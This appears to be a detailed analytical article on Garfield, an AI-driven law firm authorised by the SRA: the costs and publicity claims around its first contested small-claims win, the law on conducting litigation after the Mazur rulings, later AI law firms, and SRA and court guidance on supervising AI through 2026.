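Most of the £400 must have gone on the later stages. At Garfield's standard prices, a chaser, a letter before action and the claim documents come to £59.50, which leaves about £340 for the response to the counterclaim, the questionnaire, the witness statements and the bundle. The £2 letter, which HRD converted to $2.65, accounted for little of the cost of this case.

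A conventional solicitor would have charged several times as much. The Lawyer Portal estimates £50 to £250 for a letter before action and about £2,500 for the claim form and particulars of claim if the debt is disputed. The total of £2,550 to £2,750 is six or seven times Garfield's charge, and it does not separately price witness statements or a bundle. If the whole case took a solicitor 20 hours, which seems reasonable for four statements and a counterclaim, the bill at the guideline rates for lawyers outside London would be roughly £4,000 to £6,000. The firm's claim on Xero that it is around ten times cheaper than a traditional law firm is therefore plausible for this case, if Li's fee is left out of both totals.

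Solicitor News describes an earlier filmed contest in which Garfield and a solicitor called Jaques each drafted a document for the same client. Garfield took about ten minutes and charged £100 plus VAT. Jaques took more than three hours, at a cost of over £1,000. The assessor was impressed by both documents but preferred the solicitor's for its reasoning and structure. The client said that on price alone he would choose the AI next time.

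JustClaim, another online service, charges £99 to prepare a claim form and particulars for a debt of this size, and Taquidir could have written the documents herself for free. She paid Garfield £400 for help with every stage of a contested claim from a firm that had to answer for its mistakes.

The business probably spent far more than she did. It paid solicitors throughout and a barrister at the end, and under the small claims rules it would normally have had to cover those fees itself even if it had won. Young told Legal Futures that the case disproved the idea that legal AI takes work from lawyers, because Taquidir could not have afforded lawyers and the case "would not have existed" without Garfield. The defendant's lawyers did earn fees from the case, but the losing business paid them.

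### "Anywhere in the world"

On its web page, quoted by Foot Anstey, Garfield describes the result as the first trial victory "with the support of a regulated AI lawyer anywhere in the world". Young made a bolder claim to Legal Cheek, calling it "the first trial ever won by an AI lawyer against human opposition". By July, the firm's listing on Xero carried the narrower claim that Garfield was the first to win a contested trial with an AI lawyer regulated by the SRA.

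Young's own account of the case shows that his version is wrong. Li, a human barrister, questioned the witnesses and addressed the judge, and Young said in the same round of publicity that AI had not replaced the barrister. One Legal Cheek reader objected that an AI had drafted some documents and a barrister had won the case. Foot Anstey likewise says that this "was not autonomous litigation".

The official wording is more careful, since it mentions only "support", but its phrase "regulated AI lawyer" is questionable. The SRA licensed the firm, not the software, and no software in England is legally a lawyer. The Law Gazette's diary column, which noted that "some killjoys" had questioned the claim, put its usual interview questions to the system. Asked why it had become a lawyer, Garfield replied, "I should clarify that I am not a lawyer." It recommended that the journalist instruct a solicitor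 for legal advice. The column later found that its account was no longer active.

If "regulated AI lawyer" means a law firm whose service consists mainly of AI, the claim is probably true, since no other country was known to have authorised one by April 2026. But this also makes the record less impressive, because hardly anyone else could have set it, and even fewer could have set the Xero version.

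The claim would be very hard to defend without the word "regulated", because many conventional law firms used AI and some of them must have won trials. People without lawyers have won cases with AI too. Monash Lens' *An 'AI legal team' has won its first case* describes an Australian teacher called Baker, who had a background in IT and used several AI agents to run his own employment claim. He won at the Fair Work Commission, a tribunal designed for people without lawyers, so his win is not directly comparable with a court trial won through a law firm. His case was a purer test of AI in one respect, though, because he had no barrister.

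### One side's account

The judgment is unpublished, as is normal for a small claim, so nobody can read why Taquidir won. The judge may have found her witnesses more believable or the defendant's story inconsistent, or an email may have been decisive. As a county court decision, the judgment would not bind other judges even if it were published.

Nearly all the published details come from Garfield, and many of the articles repeat the same quotations from Young, Long, Taquidir and Li, who were all on the winning side. Young is also the source for Li's reaction, that he was "intrigued by Garfield" and "pleasantly surprised" by its work. None of the reports quotes the business or its lawyers, who would be the best people to ask about weaknesses in Garfield's documents.

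The judge made no comment on the use of AI, according to Young. He told Legal Futures that she "must have been aware" of it because Garfield's name was "all over the court papers", and he took her silence as "a true compliment". That reads too much into it, because a judge deciding whether two people made an agreement has no reason to review the drafting, and judges do not usually praise a solicitor's particulars of claim. Her silence does suggest that the papers contained no serious, obvious error, such as an invented rule, because the other side's solicitors had every reason to point one out and English judges had been quick to criticise such errors that year.

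Mark Lewis, a lawyer at Stephenson Harwood with no reported connection to the case, told Computer Weekly that the result validated Garfield's platform and showed that, used properly, "this AI works as it should". One win cannot establish that, because a creditor with a good claim and a capable barrister may well win with mediocre papers. The trial shows that Garfield could take a contested claim through every stage without missing a deadline that would have ended it, and that its documents were good enough for a barrister to use. Working out how often it manages this would require the results of all its defended claims, including any that users abandoned or settled cheaply.

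Slaughter and May, writing the week after the announcement, found no public sign that the business intended to appeal. A losing party normally has 21 days to ask for permission, so the deadline had probably passed by mid-July. The Lawyer Portal's account, dated 28 August, mentions neither an appeal nor a second trial.

It is also unclear whether Taquidir has been paid. Several reports say she "recovered" £7,000, but none mentions a payment, and Garfield did not handle enforcement when it launched.

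The Lawyer Portal says visits to Garfield's website rose by more than 1,100% after the ruling. At the county court's average pace, any claims those visitors started that summer would come to trial in mid-2027.

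## Whether the win depended on the authorisation

Tamires Camal Taquidir could have sued her client without Garfield's help, and the firm did not need authorisation to send reminders for her. The SRA's authorisation mattered to her case only if Garfield did something for her that an unauthorised company could not lawfully have done, and if she would have struggled without that help. The law on what unauthorised companies can do is fairly clear, but any account of what she would have done without Garfield is partly guesswork.

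### What the Act reserves

Schedule 2 to the *Legal Services Act 2007* defines the conduct of litigation as including "the issuing of proceedings before any court in England and Wales", which means getting a court to open a case. It also covers "the commencement, prosecution and defence" of a case, and "ancillary functions" such as formally responding to a claim. Under section 14, doing this work without being entitled to is a crime and a contempt of court. People have a defence if they did not know they were breaking the law and had no good reason to know.

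The leading judgment on the definition is the Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026) (Mazur). The judges limited the ancillary functions to formal steps, such as serving court documents on the other side. They also accepted a list of work that probably falls outside the definition, including anything done before a claim begins, legal advice, letters to the opponent, gathering evidence and instructing a barrister. Much of Garfield's work is on that list.

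A firm needs authorisation to start a claim for someone else. The Law Gazette reported that Taquidir used Garfield "to prepare and issue court proceedings", and Slaughter and May also say that it issued the claim for her.

Taquidir had the right to issue her own claim, but she could not pass that right to an unauthorised helper. The Court of Appeal discussed two earlier cases on this point. In Ndole (2018), an unauthorised company served a claim form for a client that had no solicitor. This was unlawful because the company had taken responsibility for serving the form, rather than only delivering it as a postman would. In Baxter (2023), a legal executive and her company filed a landlord's claim for possession of a property. The judge held that they had conducted litigation, but they were not punished because they had not known it was an offence.

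Garfield almost certainly needed authorisation for what it did. An unauthorised software company might argue that it only transmits claims that its users have approved, and that could be a good argument if its program did nothing else. But Garfield also checks whether the debt is too old, drafts the claim and tracks the deadlines that follow. In Baxter, the legal advice that the company had given was relevant to whether it had taken responsibility. Young's own practising certificate would not have been enough, because a law firm needs its own authorisation.

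### The Mazur rulings

A firm's licence does not entitle everyone who works there to conduct litigation. The Mazur case, which began as a dispute over a law firm's bill, raised the question of what staff without that entitlement may do.

Charles Russell Speechlys said two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, owed it more than £50,000. It hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover the money. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation, submitted the claim through the courts' online system. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, found out he had no practising certificate and objected. A deputy district judge thought a claim issued by Middleton would be "a nullity" and put the case on hold until Goldsmith Bowers explained itself.

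The SRA then told the firm that its employees could do reserved work because the firm was authorised. A more senior county court judge relied on this and let the claim continue. In the High Court, the SRA changed its position and agreed with the Law Society that the employees could not. On 16 September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon ruled that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor conducting litigation, but could not conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision.

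The ruling alarmed firms that had worked this way for years. CILEX is the professional body for legal executives, many of whom are not individually authorised to conduct litigation. It took the case to the Court of Appeal and won on 31 March 2026. Sir Colin Birss, who had praised the technology behind Garfield in 2024, gave the main judgment. He held that the "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing them and being responsible for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore do any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, as long as the solicitor remains responsible and supervises properly, and the law then treats the solicitor as the person conducting the litigation.

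The judges did not require a solicitor to approve every document beforehand. Approval may be necessary in difficult cases, but in routine ones it may be enough to hold regular meetings and sample the employee's work. The judges left the details to the regulators. Lady Justice Andrews warned that an employee who is not really acting for a solicitor still commits an offence. Coupland (2026), CILEX's chief executive, confirmed in *Mazur* in May that the decision is final.

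### When software does the work

The Court of Appeal did not mention AI, so applying its reasoning to Garfield requires inference. Only "a person" can commit the offence in section 14, so software, which is not a person in law, cannot be guilty of conducting litigation. Someone else must direct the work and answer for it, and at Garfield this is Young, acting through the licensed firm.

The answer for Taquidir's case is the same whether the system is treated as a tool, like the online form that Middleton used, or compared to an unqualified clerk, provided that Young was really in control. He co-designed the system, could stop it and, by his own account, was responsible for it. He also probably read the main documents in her case before they went out. If so, the firm would have met even the requirement that the Law Society originally argued for in the appeal, that a solicitor must approve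 each claim before it is issued. The High Court's stricter ruling, which was in force for about six months of her case, should not have been a problem either.

It is less clear whether oversight would be enough if no lawyer read the documents. Before the Court of Appeal, the SRA argued that unauthorised staff could issue simple debt claims under "rigorous systems and controls", such as a detailed flow chart that told them what to do and when to ask for help. Its barrister accepted that a solicitor might then not know that a particular claim existed. Garfield's expert system, which grew out of Young's own flow chart, fits this description well. The SRA did not say that it had Garfield in mind, but its argument would help the firm if Garfield moved to sampling.

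The argument is much weaker for the LLMs. Nobody decides in advance what an LLM will write in a witness statement, whereas a clerk can be given a flow chart to follow. A clerk can also explain a strange decision at the monthly meeting, and may lose her job over it. In law centres, which give free legal advice, one solicitor may supervise up to five caseworkers, but one solicitor at a firm like Garfield could be answerable for thousands of claims that he has never seen. A court might accept this for undefended invoices, but it would be surprising if it did so for less routine work, such as a disputed claim with a counterclaim and four witness statements.

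CILEX conceded that a solicitor could not be said to be responsible for the litigation during a year's sabbatical, though a week's holiday would be fine. A solicitor who was at work but never looked at the system's output might be in much the same position as one on sabbatical. At a licensed firm, the likely result would be disciplinary action for poor supervision, since the software cannot commit the offence.

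The Law Society had asked the SRA to explain how the High Court's ruling applied to AI. Before the appeal, CMS warned that software acting as a "proxy" for unauthorised staff might carry out reserved work, and advised firms to have an authorised lawyer sign off claims and witness statements. The appeal has removed the stricter rule behind that advice, but a firm that followed it would still be safer than one that relied on sampling alone.

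### The licence, step by step

The table applies these rulings to a small claim. The entries marked "probably" or "unclear" are inferences from the judgments.

| Step | Did Garfield need a licence? | Could an unlicensed tool lawfully help? | Could the claimant do it herself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | No | Yes, it could write and send it | Yes |
| Letter before action | No | Yes, it could write and send it | Yes |
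| Issuing the claim | Yes | It could explain the form and probably help with the wording, but she would have to submit it | Yes |
| Replying to a counterclaim | Yes, to file and serve the reply | Probably with the wording, but not by filing it for her | Yes |
| Witness statements | Unclear, because judges disagree | Probably, if she remained in charge | Yes |
| Bundle | Probably not to put it together; probably yes to file and serve it | Probably, by putting it together | Yes |
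| Instructing a barrister | Probably not | Yes, by helping her find one | Yes, if the barrister accepts clients directly |
| Speaking in court | Software cannot do this, even with a licence | It could help her prepare | Yes |

High Court decisions conflict on whether preparing a witness statement is part of conducting litigation. The judges in Ndole and Baxter thought it was, but another High Court decision had reached the opposite conclusion, and the Court of Appeal did not resolve the disagreement. Garfield drafted four witness statements for Taquidir, so the uncertainty affected a large part of its work. Because the firm was licensed, it did not need to know which view was right.

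The *Legal Services Act 2007* also reserves the preparation of certain legal "instruments", including ones that relate to court proceedings. If particulars of claim count as an instrument, a company that charges for drafting them may need a licence even if the customer files them herself. The Act does not settle whether they count, and it exempts some documents that anyone could prepare before the rules came into force. Garfield's licence also covers this work.

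The law therefore required a licence for only a few of the steps, some of which take only minutes once the documents are ready. These steps still matter, because a claim does not exist until somebody issues it, and a missed deadline can end it.

### Was Garfield on the court record?

Court records distinguish between a party with a solicitor and a litigant in person. A solicitor is normally on the record if the party has given the solicitor's business address for receiving court documents. The court and the other side then deal with the solicitor.

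None of the published accounts gives the address on Taquidir's claim form. Garfield's name was on the court papers, as Young told Legal Futures, and the firm instructed the barrister, as a solicitor on the record would. Both facts suggest that Garfield was formally representing her. But a company's name can appear on a document because its software produced it, and a solicitor can help with part of a case while the client remains a litigant in person. The Law Gazette described litigants in person as one of the groups Garfield was aimed at. The firm was more likely than not on the record, but only the court file could confirm it.

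If Garfield was on the record, it needed authorisation to act as her representative. Even if she was formally a litigant in person, the firm issued the claim for her, and under Ndole and Baxter it needed authorisation to do that lawfully.

### Other ways to bring the same claim

Taquidir's cheapest option was to represent herself with help from a general chatbot, paying the court fees and perhaps a small subscription. A chatbot could have drafted a letter before action, explained the counterclaim and turned her notes into a witness statement, and she could have filed everything without breaking any rule. The Australian teacher who won his employment case with several AI agents shows that such a win is possible.

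If she had used a chatbot, however, she would have been responsible for its mistakes. The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025) reports on a woman who represented herself in a family case and used AI to prepare an argument that cited non-existent authorities. The Court of Appeal accepted that she had not meant to mislead it and called her use of AI "entirely understandable". But in Taiwo v Homelets of Bath, which CMS describes, a claimant relied on a fabricated appeal decision, and this damaged her credibility and contributed to an order restricting her from bringing further claims.

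The licence meant that Garfield, unlike a chatbot, could file Taquidir's documents and had to answer for its work. It also gave her access to the Legal Ombudsman and the protection of compulsory insurance. These protections would have mattered if Garfield had made a costly mistake, but nothing suggests that she needed them, so they probably did not help her win. They may have persuaded her to trust the firm, though she has not said so publicly.

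The licence gave Garfield no advantage over an ordinary solicitor, who would have had the same powers and much the same duties. The main difference was the price. Suppose a solicitor charged £5,000 for the whole case. If Taquidir won and the business paid, she would keep £2,000. If she lost, she would be about £5,800 out of pocket, including court fees. She would need a 74% chance of winning to break even on average. With Garfield's £400 charge, she would need only about a 15% chance, or 22% if the barrister cost another £500. This rough calculation leaves out VAT, the counterclaim and the risk that the business would not pay.

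A freelancer relying on an unwritten agreement could hardly be sure of a 74% chance. This supports Young's claim that the case would not have existed without Garfield, at least if the only alternative was a solicitor at full price. The software made the low price possible, and the licence let the firm offer the complete service at that price.

The best comparison for judging the effect of the licence is an unlicensed AI service with equally good software. It could have sent the reminder and the letter before action, and probably drafted most of the later documents, subject to the doubts about witness statements and instruments. Taquidir would then have had to submit the claim, the reply to the counterclaim and the questionnaire herself, which might have taken an hour or two over the whole case. Many people manage this, though it is a nuisance, and a risk for someone who forgets deadlines.

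Garfield's licence protected Taquidir from two problems. If an unlicensed company had filed the claim for her, the business she was suing, which had solicitors throughout, could have asked the court to strike out the claim or put it on hold. Mazur and Stuart's objection delayed a debt claim for long enough that the dispute was still going when the High Court ruled in September 2025. Taquidir might also have been unable to recover the company's charge for issuing the claim. In Agassi, an earlier tax case discussed by the Court of Appeal, a successful litigant could not recover the cost of work that his advisers had no right to do.

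The authorisation mattered less in finding Taquidir a barrister. The judges in Mazur considered instructing counsel unlikely to need authorisation, and some barristers accept clients directly. A licensed firm can make the arrangements more easily, but Taquidir found Dominic Li through Young's personal contacts.

Any extra credibility also did little to help her at first. Young says in Litigating AI that a regulated law firm's letterhead has "some punch", and this may well persuade many debtors to pay, but this one hired solicitors and made a counterclaim. At trial, the judge had to decide between two accounts of an oral agreement, and the claimant's choice of law firm was irrelevant to that.

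### Did the safeguards help or hinder?

The ban on proposing case law probably did Taquidir very little harm, because the dispute was mainly about what two people had agreed. There are plenty of precedents on when a conversation amounts to a contract, but the ban applied only to the software, so the barrister, Li, was free to cite them at the hearing.

The ban on citing cases may even have helped Taquidir. A judge choosing between two witnesses will pay attention to anything that makes one of them look unreliable. An invented precedent in her papers could have damaged her, as one damaged the claimant in Taiwo, even though it had nothing to do with her agreement. This assumes that the system would have cited cases without the ban, and that neither Young nor Li would have caught a fake one.

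Her approval of each document was probably more useful. There was no written contract to check against, so the software had only her account, any messages and invoices she supplied, and what other witnesses said. She was best placed to notice if a draft changed the terms she remembered. Any other witnesses had to check their own statements.

Young's checking could have made more difference than either of these safeguards, but he could have given the same help at a conventional firm.

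### If the SRA had refused

If the SRA had refused to authorise Garfield, Young might still have continued the project. He could have offered a version that prepared documents for users to file themselves and left out any drafting that turned out to need a licence. The main uncertainty is whether Taquidir would have used that version and persevered with it.

She told Legal Futures she had thought that recovering the money might be "too stressful, expensive and time-consuming", and that Garfield made it possible for her to "keep going". This is good evidence that the service mattered to her, but weaker evidence that the licence did, because she did not say which part of the service made the difference and her comments appeared in the firm's publicity. An unlicensed version might have been enough if the price or the drafting made the difference, but the licence was essential if she needed someone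 else to deal with the court for her.

The evidence shows that Garfield could not lawfully have issued and run her claim without authorisation. She could plausibly have given up without a service of this kind, but this rests on her own account and Young's. There is no good evidence that she would have lost if she had reached the same hearing by another route, with the same witnesses and barrister.

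## Later AI firms and new guidance, to December 2026

When the SRA licensed Garfield on 14 March 2025, it also excused the firm from the rule that a law firm must have a practising address, a physical place in England or Wales where it does its regulated work. The SRA reasoned that Garfield could not have one because its software would do all that work online. It added in its *Register of waivers* that Garfield's success might "open the way for future tools" in other areas of law.

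The concession was small. Garfield's owners and managers lived in the UK, and the firm would hold no client money or paper files, so the SRA thought it could still reach the people responsible. It required the firm to keep a registered office and a contact address in England and Wales, but set no condition on the quality of the software's work.

### Valla

A month later, before it had told the public about Garfield, the SRA granted a more unusual waiver covering solicitors at Valla Limited, which helps people with legal claims but is not a regulated law firm. From 16 April 2025 to 15 April 2027, they may do "regulated claims management", which the SRA's rules normally forbid solicitors to do outside a regulated firm. This work includes investigating certain kinds of claim and advising and representing the people who bring them.

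The SRA regulates Valla's solicitors but not the company, so it used the waiver's conditions to impose duties that a licensed firm would have anyway. Solicitors must carry out or supervise all claims management. Valla must maintain insurance of up to £5 million per claim and tell users what protections they have, and it must not hold their money. On request, it must also give the SRA data about customer satisfaction, its fees, how it assesses the merits of cases and how its solicitors supervise the work.

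These terms are more informative than anything in Garfield's licence, but they don't mention AI, though the SRA has called the work AI-assisted, or specify how much of the AI's output a solicitor must read. On paper, Valla's arrangement is more conventional because solicitors handle the claims with the help of software, whereas Garfield's software handles the claim and a solicitor checks it. The SRA must decide by April 2027 whether to renew the waiver. If it published Valla's data, outsiders could see for the first time how supervision of such a service works in practice.

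### LawFairy

LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, is a closer successor to Garfield. Its founder, Raj Panasar, was a partner at two international law firms. He learnt to code, left in 2021 and turned the immigration rules into a set of decision paths. For £149, a user gets a report on which visa, settlement or nationality routes are open to them and why. The system can also create some of the application documents.

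Commentators disagree about whether LawFairy counts as AI. Thomas described it as delivering its services entirely through AI, but Legal Futures titled its article *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, and Panasar avoids the word because people now associate it with LLMs. LawFairy is in effect an expert system like the one that controls Garfield. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that it uses generative AI in the interface, but not to decide legal conclusions.

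Its human oversight is much lighter than Garfield's. Panasar told Legal Futures that the system needed no ongoing supervision because thousands of tests, some by immigration lawyers, had shown that its answers were correct. At Garfield, a lawyer was still checking every LLM-drafted document in April 2026. Panasar presumably meant that no lawyer reads each report, because the SRA's rules still require an experienced lawyer to supervise a firm's regulated work. He also said he would update the decision paths himself when the law changes.

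This approach only suits questions with definite answers. Sebastian Jenks, LawFairy's head of commercial, told Thomas that when a question calls for judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, the system organises the evidence and flags the question for a human. Instead of giving that advice itself, LawFairy refers users to a panel of 12 law firms and a few consultant solicitors, who charge separately.

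The SRA said it authorised LawFairy "in the same way" as any other firm. Panasar called the process "rigorous" and said the turning point came when officials understood that the rules were built into the system and that they could audit its decisions. Both accounts are plausible, since the SRA had to understand the software before it could apply its ordinary tests.

In November 2026, LawFairy announced its first completed case for a consumer, a Swiss man it called Tony. His immigration adviser had prepared an application under the wrong visa category. According to Rose, LawFairy identified the right one and put him in touch with a solicitor, Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe of Setfords, the same day. She found further unresolved problems and took the corrected application forward, and Tony got his visa in September. This account comes from the firm and concerns one satisfied client, so it doesn't show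 how often LawFairy's reports are right.

### Conclusive Legal and Alecto

Conclusive Legal, which the SRA regulates, launched on 24 November 2026 and handles bigger disputes than Garfield. In Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026), Conclusive's founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, compares its AI to a junior lawyer "doing the grunt work". The AI produces first drafts, and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm.

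Garfield also launched with full checking, but Conclusive Legal charges enough to continue it. Conclusive Legal's letter before action costs £795 in a fast-track case, including a half-hour call, compared with £7.50 at Garfield. Taking a typical case to trial on the intermediate track, the next level up, costs £12,265 plus the barrister's and court fees. Clients are also paying for a solicitor's advice on strategy, which Fitzgerald considers the most valuable part of the service.

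Fitzgerald says the AI can use only a constantly updated collection of trusted sources and authorities, which leaves "no room" for hallucinations. That is too strong, because an LLM can misdescribe a real case as well as invent one. The collection suggests that the firm's AI works with case law, so the SRA apparently does not treat the ban on Garfield proposing case law as a general rule for AI firms. Fitzgerald also told Legal Futures that the system found all but one of 152 issues planted in a test document. Garfield has published nothing as specific, but the test measured how much the AI missed, not how often it made something up.

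The Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which oversees specialist property lawyers, regulates Alecto, an "AI-native" firm that handles house purchases. The SRA does not. Alecto promises that its technology "reads, checks and chases" every part of a move while the customer's own conveyancer makes every decision that matters. Rose (2026), in *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*, reports that its staff grew from three in January to 85 in November, so it still depends heavily on people. Alecto says it has acted on more than £1 billion of property transactions, but Rose found little sign of this in the official statistics. The Land Registry recorded 23 applications from Alecto in October, compared with 10,396 from one of the market's major firms.

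| Provider | Regulator | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | SRA | Manages the claim and drafts documents | The user approves each step, and a lawyer checks what LLMs draft (April 2026) |
| Valla | SRA, for its solicitors only | Assists with claims | Solicitors do or supervise all the claims management |
| LawFairy | SRA | Applies immigration rules and writes a report | No routine supervision, according to its founder; outside solicitors give further advice |
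| Conclusive Legal | SRA | Writes first drafts | A solicitor checks everything and advises on strategy |
| Alecto | Council for Licensed Conveyancers | Reads documents, checks them and chases progress | A conveyancer makes the important decisions |

LawFairy is the only later firm that claims to need less human checking than Garfield, and it does not let an LLM decide the law. None of the later firms has repeated Young's suggestion that a lawyer may soon do more harm than good by checking an LLM's drafts.

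### The supervision guidance of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the SRA published new guidance on supervision, which it had rewritten after the Court of Appeal ruled in Mazur that unauthorised staff may do litigation tasks for a solicitor who remains responsible. The guidance grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, and included a section on AI for the first time.

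The SRA's *Effective supervision* says, in a three-sentence section, that AI output should get "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and that an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for the service. The SRA did not specify whether a lawyer must read every document or only a sample.

The pages on supervising staff are more useful to Garfield, although the SRA did not write them for software. A solicitor may delegate through a standard work process instead of giving instructions on each case, as long as anything unusual goes to the supervisor. If the work is low-risk and standardised, the supervisor may need to check only a small sample, which should include work that nobody has asked him to look at. For high-risk work, he may need to know something about every file. The amount of checking should also depend on how much judgement the work requires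 and the experience of the person doing it.

This guidance would probably let Garfield check only a sample of its polite chaser letters and simple undefended claims, but not of its witness statements or replies to counterclaims. Young's plan for risk-based sampling is therefore compatible with the guidance in principle.

The SRA illustrates the limits with fictional cases, several of which could easily happen at a software firm. In one, a conveyancing firm uses a template to advise on a developer's leases and fails to update it when the leases change. Nobody notices for over five years, and a tribunal fines the firm £15,000. An out-of-date rule in Garfield's or LawFairy's system could go unnoticed in the same way. Another firm pays £30,000 after its claims handlers send identical letters to potential defendants and ignore information they have already received. At a third firm, a supervisor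 is too busy to look at ten paralegals' high-volume work more than once every few months, and the SRA considers this supervision ineffective.

In its guidance, the SRA wants supervision always to include direct discussion between the supervisor and the person doing the work, which makes no sense when software does the work. Regular tests, error logs and a review after each change to the software could serve the same purpose, but the SRA has not specified which of these it would accept.

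It does expect solicitors to record their reasons for the controls they choose. Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), predicts that these records will matter more to the SRA than whether someone checked a particular output. She expects the SRA to ask why a firm chose a system and what risks it identified beforehand. Young should find those questions easier to answer than most solicitors, since he helped to build his firm's system. But Dimitrova's argument undervalues checking, because a firm can keep good procurement records and still put a false statement before a judge.

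### The warning notice of August 2026

On 17 August 2026 the SRA issued a warning notice, a formal statement of concern about how firms are behaving. It creates no new rules, but the SRA can discipline firms that fail to pay proper attention to it. *Misuse of AI* (2026) deals mainly with false information in court and other documents, and with confidential information in unsuitable AI tools.

The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*. It was still investigating cases about inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. Judges made some of the reports about false material, and solicitors who had relied on faulty output reported themselves. The total is small for a whole profession, at less than one report a week, but it covers suspected rather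 than proven misconduct and excludes errors that nobody noticed or reported. The SRA has not published a breakdown by type of firm, so the figure doesn't show whether firms like Garfield are safer or riskier than others.

The notice applies to only part of Garfield's system. The SRA defines AI as technology that can produce results nobody has "explicitly determined or programmed in advance". Garfield's LLMs fit that definition, but its expert system does not, and neither do LawFairy's decision paths. A firm must still provide a competent service whatever software it uses, so it could break the rules if its code contained a wrong deadline, even though the notice does not cover that code.

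Under the notice, the firm must be sure that any case it cites is genuine and relevant. Garfield's ban on its LLMs proposing case law largely meets this requirement. But the SRA is equally concerned about invented facts and other incorrect information, so somebody must also check the dates, sums and events in a draft. The firm also needs effective controls over the technology.

The SRA also warns that paid tools may be unsafe for confidential data, so an "enterprise grade" product may not be enough. A firm must satisfy itself that client data stays in a secure environment, that unauthorised outsiders cannot see it, that the supplier keeps it no longer than necessary, and that nobody uses it to train a model without explicit and appropriate permission. Young could meet these requirements with a suitable contract and technical settings, but he has not published the details of either.

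The SRA calls "appropriate human oversight" essential, so an AI firm would struggle to argue that it needs none. Oversight could still mean sampling and testing rather than reading every page. The SRA says it sets standards and lets firms decide how to meet them. Garfield can therefore change its method without asking permission, but it cannot be sure in advance that the SRA will approve.

### Who watches the person in charge?

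Young is Garfield's chief executive and holds both of its compliance roles. The SRA has proposed a rule against some such arrangements, because a person who can make every important decision alone is badly placed to report the firm if one of those decisions is bad.

In *Strengthening effective oversight*, Aileen Armstrong, the SRA's executive director for strategy and policy, explains that the rule would stop anyone who can "unilaterally" make significant management decisions from being a compliance officer. It would apply to firms with a turnover of more than £600,000 or more than £2 million of client money, with some exceptions. It would not require different people to hold the two compliance roles, so an independent lawyer at Garfield could hold both.

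The rule would almost certainly not apply to Garfield at its present size. The firm told the SRA it would hold no client money. At £59.50 per claim for the letters and claim documents, it would need about 10,000 claims a year to reach £600,000. Even then, the rule would affect Young only if he could make the major decisions without Long or anyone else.

The rule is not in force. The Legal Services Board approved it, and the SRA planned to introduce it from January 2027, but small firms protested that it could put some of them out of business. Rose (2026) reported the SRA's pause on 30 September in *SRA announces "pause" to compliance officer rule changes*. On 22 October the SRA confirmed that no changes would start in January and that it would test alternatives (Rose, 2026, *SRA pushes "proactive supervision" as it mulls compliance role reform*). Meanwhile, it is looking more closely at firms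 it considers high-risk and asking them to show that their compliance officers are independent enough.

Turnover is a poor measure of risk at an AI firm, because a firm that charges £7.50 a letter can send thousands of faulty letters without coming near the threshold. Garfield could separate the roles voluntarily by making one of its consultant solicitors the compliance officer for legal practice.

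### Witness statements written with AI

Proposed court rules could affect Garfield more directly than anything the SRA did in 2026. A Civil Justice Council working group chaired by Sir Colin Birss considered whether the courts need rules on lawyers' use of AI to prepare documents. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the group supported the technology as a way to cut costs and widen access to justice, provided that it did not damage confidence in the rule of law.

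In February the group proposed that lawyers should have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare a witness statement for trial. According to Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026), this meant that AI should not generate, edit or rephrase any part of the statement. Particulars of claim and skeleton arguments, however, would need no declaration if they carried the name of a lawyer who took professional responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*.

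The February proposal would have stopped Garfield from drafting statements in any case the proposal covered. Garfield drafted four for Taquidir, and no lawyer could honestly have declared that they were drafted without AI.

On 30 October, Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reported the Council's final recommendation that AI use in witness statements and expert reports should be disclosed to the court. This seems a softer approach, since a duty to disclose AI use implies that some use is acceptable. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the Council wants this in a new practice direction, a set of detailed instructions that supplements the court rules, though the Council can only recommend one.

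It is unclear whether the requirement would apply to small claims. Most of the rules on written evidence do not apply on the small claims track, so a declaration added to those rules might not bind Garfield's users unless the new practice direction extended it to them. The practice direction's treatment of people without lawyers could also matter, because some of Garfield's users may formally be representing themselves. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, lists people without lawyers among the subjects of the recommendations.

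If it did apply, Garfield could probably go on drafting statements, but the other side would know that AI had drafted them and could question the witness about the wording. Suppose an electrician told the system that her customer "seemed happy", but the statement says he "confirmed that the work was satisfactory". A barrister would then be more likely to ask whether those were her words. Garfield could protect its users by keeping each witness's original answers and changing them as little as possible. It already has good reason to do so, because the SRA's code forbids solicitors from influencing the substance of evidence.

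The February proposal on other documents would also make sampling riskier for Young. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* reported that by August the Council had decided not to extend the disclosure requirement beyond witness statements. But its original reason for exempting particulars of claim was that a named lawyer would take responsibility for them. Young could put his name on particulars he had never read, but a judge who found a serious error in them would be unlikely to sympathise.

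### Still case by case

The SRA does not appear to have published separate criteria for authorising AI firms by early December 2026. It still applies its ordinary tests to each applicant.

The government's Advisory AI Growth Lab lets selected organisations test AI products with advice from regulators, and legal services are its first sector. When the government was planning the lab, the SRA suggested that such a scheme could include some flexibility in the rules. The version that opened for applications in 2026 works within existing requirements, according to the SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services*, so a place in it is not a licence. The SRA's proposed business plan for 2026/27 also included strengthening its Innovate team, New Law Journal reported. Both measures should help applicants understand the rules, and the SRA has promised more guidance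 on AI.

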